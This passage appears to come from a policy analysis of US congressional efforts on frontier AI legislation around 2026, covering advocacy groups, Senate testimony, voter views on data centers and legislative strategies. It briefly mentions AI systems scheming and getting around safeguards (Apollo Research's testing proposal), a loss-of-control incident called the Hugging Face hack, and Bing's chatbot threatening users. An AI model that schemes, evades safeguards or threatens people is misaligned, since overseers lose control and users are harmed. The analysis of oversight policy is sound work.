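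Safety groups have been better at changing or stopping bills than at passing them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertising against preemption may have helped persuade Lori Trahan to leave stronger state laws in place in her November revision, although the Democratic election victory probably influenced her too. Opposing preemption was also unusually easy for these groups because state officials and child safety advocates opposed it.

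Safety advocates disagree about what to ask for. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes some who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI capabilities and others who would rather keep the most responsible developers in the lead. The second group may see Anthropic as an ally, but to the first it is part of the problem, and the movement's dependence on its money is a serious weakness. If Anthropic stopped supporting regulation, no other donor is known to be ready to replace its $40 million.

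### Who testified in the Senate

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Senator Blumenthal held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from those hearings and concluded that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry."

The paper's appendix supports a milder version of that claim. It lists 21 witnesses:

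- 8 from technology companies, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic
- 5 researchers or former employees with current or past ties to the industry
- 3 other academics
- 3 from media companies or their trade associations
- 1 state election official
- 1 policy adviser from a California civic group

This list doesn't match the main text, which gives ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. On either count, industry had more witnesses than any other group. Nobody represented a labor union or a national consumer organization.

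Leach identifies three ideas that company witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it. Senators who accept the second idea have little reason to propose slowing AI development. An Nvidia executive said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause in AI development was going to happen.

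However, Leach's method cannot show that the witnesses gave senators these ideas. Booker spoke before the Nvidia executive did, and people outside the industry had been saying the same things for years. The study also does not compare its findings with other committees or with hearings on other technologies.

The witness list is also a poor measure of how much senators heard about catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn about it, both testified, as did former OpenAI insiders Helen Toner and William Saunders. Altman asked for licensing of powerful models when he testified, and Blumenthal later co-sponsored the testing bill. But no witness at these hearings could tell senators that a large membership in their home states was waiting for them to act.

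Outside groups had trouble being heard elsewhere too. In June 2023, Hickok and Rotenberg joined Encode in asking Schumer to open the Senate's AI meetings to the public and to include people harmed by AI systems. Schumer kept the meetings closed.

### Two issues with people behind them

Senators could meet victims of the harm that the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 addressed. Elliston Berry was a 14-year-old in Texas when a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and other girls and posted them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed online for about nine months, until the office of her senator, Ted Cruz, contacted the company. Cruz introduced the bill in June 2024, and Berry and her mother campaigned for it. Melania Trump joined them in early 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 that April, and President Trump signed it in May.

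The law makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. This duty applies to some of the largest companies in the world, but complying costs little, several big platforms endorsed the bill, and hardly any member wanted to explain a vote against teenage victims. Cruz's sponsorship probably helped too, so it is impossible to know how far the bill would have got without Berry. Frontier bills have no witness like her, because their supporters are trying to prevent harms that haven't happened.

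Electricity costs have a different kind of constituency. In September 2026, the House passed a bill on how data centers affect energy costs while eleven AI bills that had cleared committee were still waiting for a vote. Electricity customers are as numerous as the people a testing law would protect, so Olson's theory seems to predict that they would also stay unorganized. But they get an electricity bill every month, and they can blame an increase on a data center they can see. Residents near a proposed data center are also a small group with a lot to lose, the kind Olson expected to organize.

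In November, voters in ten states went against the industry on 40 of 41 local data center measures, according to Gage. Other tallies differ by a measure or two or include more measures, but all are lopsided. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against data centers or technology companies. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

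Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to connect this anger to AI safety by proposing a data center moratorium that would last at least until Congress requires federal review of AI products. There is no sign yet that opponents of local data centers will push for a federal testing law.

### What did voters mean?

The public worries about AI. Hickok and Rotenberg report that in Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

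People can say they favor AI rules without ever calling a representative, joining a group or changing their vote over the issue. A member of Congress has to worry only about the people who will do at least one of those things.

In the NBC News exit poll in November, 56% of voters considered AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. DCD's *NBC exit poll* adds that 87% called them a factor of some kind. But in an NBC poll shortly before the election, only 3% considered them the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both results can be true because respondents could name many major factors in the exit poll but only one top issue in the earlier poll. More voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war as important factors than cited data centers, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

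It is also unclear what the 56% had in mind. Some news accounts say the exit poll question was about "AI and data centers," while others say "AI data centers." With the second wording, a voter who had never heard of frontier models could honestly say yes. Even with the first, voters who fear human extinction and voters who object to noise from a cooling plant would give the same answer.

Other evidence points mainly to costs and local effects. Reason says voters' main concern about data centers is higher electricity prices. In the exit poll, 76% opposed building one in their community. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

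Concern about jobs is another plausible source of pressure for these bills. It is common among young adults but hasn't yet produced much political debate. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studied 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. Speeches on AI and work were still under 1% of the total in 2026, and the responses speakers proposed were far more often to encourage AI (55%) than to restrict it (22%). Opposition parties favored regulation more than governing parties did. If the same is true in Washington, some Democratic support for strict AI rules may fade once the party holds the White House.

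The congressional results are no clearer. When Newsweek published *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 15 House Republicans had lost, and the magazine rated the records of 13 of them as favorable to AI. But Republicans generally support data centers, so that figure means little without the same share for Republicans who kept their seats. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed having a data center nearby but voted Republican anyway. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, perhaps because their Republican opponents had adopted the same position.

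Newsweek found that Republican and Democratic lawmakers held similar views, on average, about AI safety and regulation, and that only data centers divided them sharply by party. Data centers may therefore interest more voters in AI policy while making it harder to win the Republican votes that a frontier bill needs.

### What a constituency would look like

A better poll would include separate questions about electricity, jobs, harm to children and mass-casualty risks, then a question about which of these had changed the person's vote. It would also include a tradeoff, such as slower access to new medicines, though the results would still measure only what people say.

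Behavior would be more convincing evidence. Congressional offices log calls and letters, and a large number about a named frontier bill would show that people outside the safety groups were following it. It would also show this if a large organization with other priorities, such as a union or a church, used some of its influence on one. The teachers' unions that helped fund Guardrails Alliance come closest, but Gage says the group's main concern is who controls AI rather than whether people could lose control of it.

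The most persuasive evidence of voter pressure would be a member of Congress who lost a seat, or nearly did, for opposing a frontier bill. The New York primary is only weak evidence, in that both leading candidates apparently thought a record on AI safety would help them. Voters in most districts have had no way to apply such pressure, because no bill that would bind frontier developers has reached a recorded floor vote in either chamber.

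## What do the outcomes imply for legislative strategy?

No frontier AI bill has had a floor vote, so advocates have little direct evidence of what would get one passed. They argue for at least six strategies, but only one, putting narrow provisions into must-pass bills, has worked repeatedly in Congress.

| Strategy | What has happened so far | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Put narrow provisions in must-pass bills | AI provisions in four defense acts since fiscal 2021; CAISI funding since fiscal 2024 | Repeated outcomes |
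| Build a coalition for one standalone bill | The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed; no frontier bill has | One case, on another subject |
| Trade preemption for federal duties | Preemption alone failed twice in 2025; no trade has had a vote | Untested |
| Pass state laws first | Three states have frontier laws; Congress has not followed | Repeated in the states, untested in Congress |
| Keep a text ready for the next shock | Laws followed some disasters in other fields; none followed the AI warnings of 2026 | Selected cases from other fields |
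| Write voluntary commitments into law | The COINS Act codified existing federal rules on investment | One loosely related case |

### Narrow provisions in must-pass bills

Americans for Responsible Innovation called five AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act "wins worth celebrating." The group says it advocated for the security rules for Pentagon contractors, helped keep the model assessment section in the final text, and helped shape both chambers' versions of the AGI steering committee. It expects the contractor rules to give AI companies a commercial reason to build in security, and the assessments to set precedents for later oversight. The final negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell whether these provisions would have passed without the group.

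Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for scheming, is similarly enthusiastic in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). One of the seven lets the Pentagon set up research institutes to develop ways to evaluate AI systems before deployment. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress has since called for more guardrails on military AI in the fiscal 2027 act.

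Small provisions can grow. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill. Later defense acts expanded it.

However, none of the AI provisions stops a company from releasing a dangerous model to the public. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, complained in May 2025 that most AI bills in Congress covered voluntary standards, export controls or subsidies. None of these would make an American developer guard against catastrophe. A series of small successes could also persuade members that they had already dealt with the problem.

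The usual reply, made by Bullock, is that the government should build expertise before it needs strict rules. This supports funding CAISI more than it supports giving the Pentagon more tasks, because most bills that would bind developers leave enforcement to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Green-Lowe's own group also used the strategy, submitting fifteen proposals for the fiscal 2026 defense and spending bills.

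Wording can make these provisions harder to ignore. The Pentagon's model assessment team must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, while the AGI steering committee has to submit only one report. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that future AI provisions require regular briefings.

### A coalition for one standalone bill

The Center for AI Policy advocated going straight to a strong federal law. Green-Lowe argued that only Congress can reliably overrule companies worth billions, and that its decisions last. A new president can cancel an executive order, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws.

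The group published a model bill in April 2024, which it announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A year later, it revised the bill to appeal to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on officials. The new version, described by Green-Lowe and on the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* page, had five main parts:

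- Developers of the most advanced systems would need a permit, which would depend on an independent private audit.
- A small federal office would check the audits and could block a deployment if it found an audit inadequate.
- The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and verify their customers, and wholesalers would have to report large sales of AI chips.
- Companies that jointly caused a catastrophe could each be liable for all the damage, and groups of victims could sue if they had lost at least $1 billion.
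- The government could act at once against a system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

No member of Congress introduced it, although the group held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Green-Lowe's account suggests two reasons: offices were barely willing to consider any binding duty on American developers, and most wanted to support only bills that could pass. Those offices kept asking what other groups thought of the proposal, but other groups have little reason to take a position on a bill without a sponsor.

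Green-Lowe also blamed wars, leadership fights, the budget and the 2024 election for distracting Congress from milder AI bills. Those distractions can't explain why the model bill had no sponsor, since one member can introduce a bill without floor time.

Asking for less might have helped, but the group had already ruled out its most ambitious goal. Its staff got "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting when they brought up a ban or pause on superintelligence research, but were invited back when they discussed mandatory audits. Green-Lowe left the milder bills mostly to other organizations, expecting Congress to pass them once it returned to AI. That was too optimistic, since a bill to put CAISI into law still had not passed by December 2026, despite support from both parties.

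By then, members had put forward bills with many of the same parts, such as approval before release, developer liability and licensed auditors. The model bill probably came too early, although combining so many new powers in one text must also have made it hard to sponsor.

Having several sponsors creates a different problem, because supporters have to agree on one bill. In September 2026, people who spoke to Gold thought only the bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating had a chance of passing before 2027. Meanwhile, Representative Ro Khanna wanted certification of new models, criminal penalties and a new agency. OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to favor "meaningful action over policy perfection."

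Lehane's advice makes sense if Congress will return to the subject soon. If it won't, a weak law could use up political support for years. Supporters of a stricter text can point to the SAFE draft, which Hashim and colleagues describe as the only bipartisan bill of the three now competing. But the draft has only one Republican backer and would need many more votes to pass.

### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

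The FRONTIER Act's sponsors presented the July version as a way to get uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). For safety advocates, preemption is attractive because Republicans want it and might make concessions to get it.

Bullock's advice to trade one issue at a time fits the criticism of the June draft. But the July bill, which nearly followed that advice, never had a markup, so nobody knows whether it would have won enough votes.

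The trade could also go wrong after enactment. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that nothing in the July bill ties the preemption to the federal duties. A court could strike down the requirement to publish safety information but leave the ban on state rules in force, so the public would have neither set of protections. Adding a sentence that ends the preemption if the federal duties stop applying could fix this.

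Trahan has, for now, lost her main Republican partner on the trade. Obernolte has not formally signed on to her revised bill, although she says they are still talking.

### One testing duty under three strategies

The imaginary Frontier Model Testing Act would require developers to let CAISI test each frontier model before release. A similar real proposal, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would introduce tests before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. The table shows how the imaginary act would change under the first three strategies.

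| | Must-pass provision | Standalone bill | Preemption trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | The Pentagon may buy a frontier model only after testing it | Every frontier developer must let CAISI test a model before release | The same duty, and states may not require their own tests |
| **Committees** | Armed Services | Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce, and Science | The same as for the standalone bill |
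| **Vehicle** | Defense authorization act | Its own bill | Its own bill, or a larger package if leaders agree |
| **Likely opponents** | Pentagon officials who want faster purchases; some suppliers | The White House; campaign groups that favor light regulation; some developers | State legislators; some safety groups; Democrats who want stronger state laws |
| **Main loss** | Control over public releases | Time, and probably some of the duty's force | Stricter state tests in the future |

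Apollo Research recommends that the Pentagon test models for scheming and test whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around them. The Pentagon would run these tests as part of its normal testing of new equipment and compare the results with failure rates it had set in advance. Congress could add these tests to the assessment section of the fiscal 2026 act and make passing them a condition of purchase.

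But the duty would no longer apply "before release," because the Pentagon could be testing a model that the public already uses.

A standalone bill could keep the whole duty, but its sponsors might have to weaken that duty to win enough votes. They could drop the power to block a release, or let developers run the tests themselves. In September's Senate talks, for example, negotiators were considering only a general duty of care.

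Under the preemption trade, sponsors would offer Republicans a single national rule and might get the federal duty sooner. States would lose little at first, because none of the three state frontier laws makes developers submit a model to government testing before release. States would mainly lose the chance to require such tests later, perhaps after CAISI had proved slow or lenient.

### State laws first

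Advocates can also get state laws passed and wait for companies to ask Congress for a single rule. OpenAI has now made roughly that request. Its framework would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach called "reverse federalism," according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). It would also strengthen CAISI and have it measure how far AI systems can improve themselves.

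Members of Congress have also borrowed text from state laws. Bullock found that the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan copied some of California's transparency provisions almost word for word. States can therefore test provisions before Congress adopts them and give federal sponsors something to trade for Republican support.

Green-Lowe doubted that state laws would survive. The federal government can override them or pressure governors, as members of Congress from California did before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, in 2024. States also have less money than the companies they regulate. The civil division of California's Justice Department had $20 million, less than Meta spent on lobbying in 2024.

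California passed a lighter law a year after the veto, and two more states followed. Congress has failed to override any of these laws, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

A harder problem is that companies will ask Congress to copy the state rules they already find acceptable. If advocates accept both those rules and preemption, the lightest state laws could become the upper limit on regulation nationwide. The federal rulemaking that Bullock favors could raise that limit, but only if the Commerce Department used its power.

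### A finished text for the next shock

Green-Lowe believes advocates wasted an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from leading AI figures alarmed Congress. The safety movement had no concrete proposal and no political network to support one. The Center for AI Policy wrote its model bill partly so that Congress would have a plan it already understood when the next crisis came.

Green-Lowe's examples include the Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Having a bill already drafted matters more when Congress moves as fast as it did in 2001. Both examples come from a list of crises that produced laws, so they can't show how often a crisis leads to no law.

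September 2026 was a better test than 2023 because the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was ready. It got no vote, so a finished bill is not enough unless leaders schedule a vote on it.

A bill drafted in advance may also fail to cover the disaster that occurs. The kill switch bill's exception for structured testing, for example, might have excluded the Hugging Face hack. Advocates can reduce this risk by checking their draft against each new incident and keeping members of both parties involved in the revisions.

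Deciding on emergency powers and their limits before a disaster also makes a government less likely to underreact or overreact. Green-Lowe argues that a government with no plan could respond too weakly while officials work out what they are allowed to do, or too strongly, for instance by nationalizing all advanced AI after a minor incident. Preparation does not help if the first disaster is too large or too fast for any government to contain.

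### Voluntary commitments in statute

The White House Accord is an obvious starting point for Congress. A short bill could require the companies to keep the outside auditors they are hiring this month and give the auditors' findings to CAISI.

*Congress moves at tech pace* explains why a statute matters by comparing two federal investigative bodies. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 without a statute of its own. The board investigated a major Microsoft breach and was examining Chinese hacks of American phone companies when the Trump administration dissolved it in January 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is established by statute and has lasted almost sixty years. One pair of agencies can't prove that those with statutes always last longer, but a president can't abolish an agency that Congress has established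 by law.

Companies can also abandon their commitments. Green-Lowe says, for example, that OpenAI broke its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research and faced no financial consequences. Even if most companies keep their promises, one holdout could release a dangerous model.

Companies rarely volunteer for anything that would seriously hurt them, so a law that copies their commitments could set a low standard. Companies may also promise less if they expect Congress to make every promise binding. Sponsors could instead copy only the structure, such as the auditors and incident reports, and let a regulator raise the standards over time. But companies would then have more reason to oppose the bill, and the strategy would lose much of its political advantage.

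### The case for waiting

Some people think Congress is right not to pass any of these bills yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them before arguing against their view. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should keep existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimates of the probability of an AGI disaster are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them.

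In a 2024 article, seventeen researchers took the more moderate position that the government should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting any policy that would commit it heavily. This concern is sensible, particularly for statutes, because Congress rarely repeals them. Green-Lowe sees that as an advantage, but it means bad laws tend to last too.

Others worry more about how regulation would affect American companies. By mid-2025, the race with China had become the main concern about AI in Congress, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). If testing delayed American models for months but did not delay Chinese ones, the law could shift power to China without reducing the global risk. Green-Lowe replies that the model bill's security rules and customer checks would slow the flow of American technology to China more than the audits would slow American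 companies. That is plausible, but nobody has measured either effect.

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence can make the evidence harder to get, because companies control much of it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. A record without disasters can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI laws to help governments identify and study risks.

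They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's use of the same argument. The comparison shows that companies can abuse the argument, but it doesn't show that today's skeptics are wrong. Some of the evidence has also changed since 2024. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical since the Hugging Face hack, although no AI system has caused mass casualties.

The case for delaying incident reporting and testing is therefore weak, because both would produce the missing evidence. The case for delaying SAFE's limits on the growth of AI capabilities is much stronger, because there is no agreed way to measure that growth. Many people who favor waiting could accept a law that builds expertise now and leaves the most burdensome decisions for later. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, promotes a version of this approach called "radical optionality" and argues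 that the case for preserving the government's options is overwhelming for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible.

Congress could also impose duties that take effect only when models reach a specified level of danger, or give a law an expiry date so that members have to reconsider it. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad law but could end a good one, as the lapse of the pandemic preparedness law shows.
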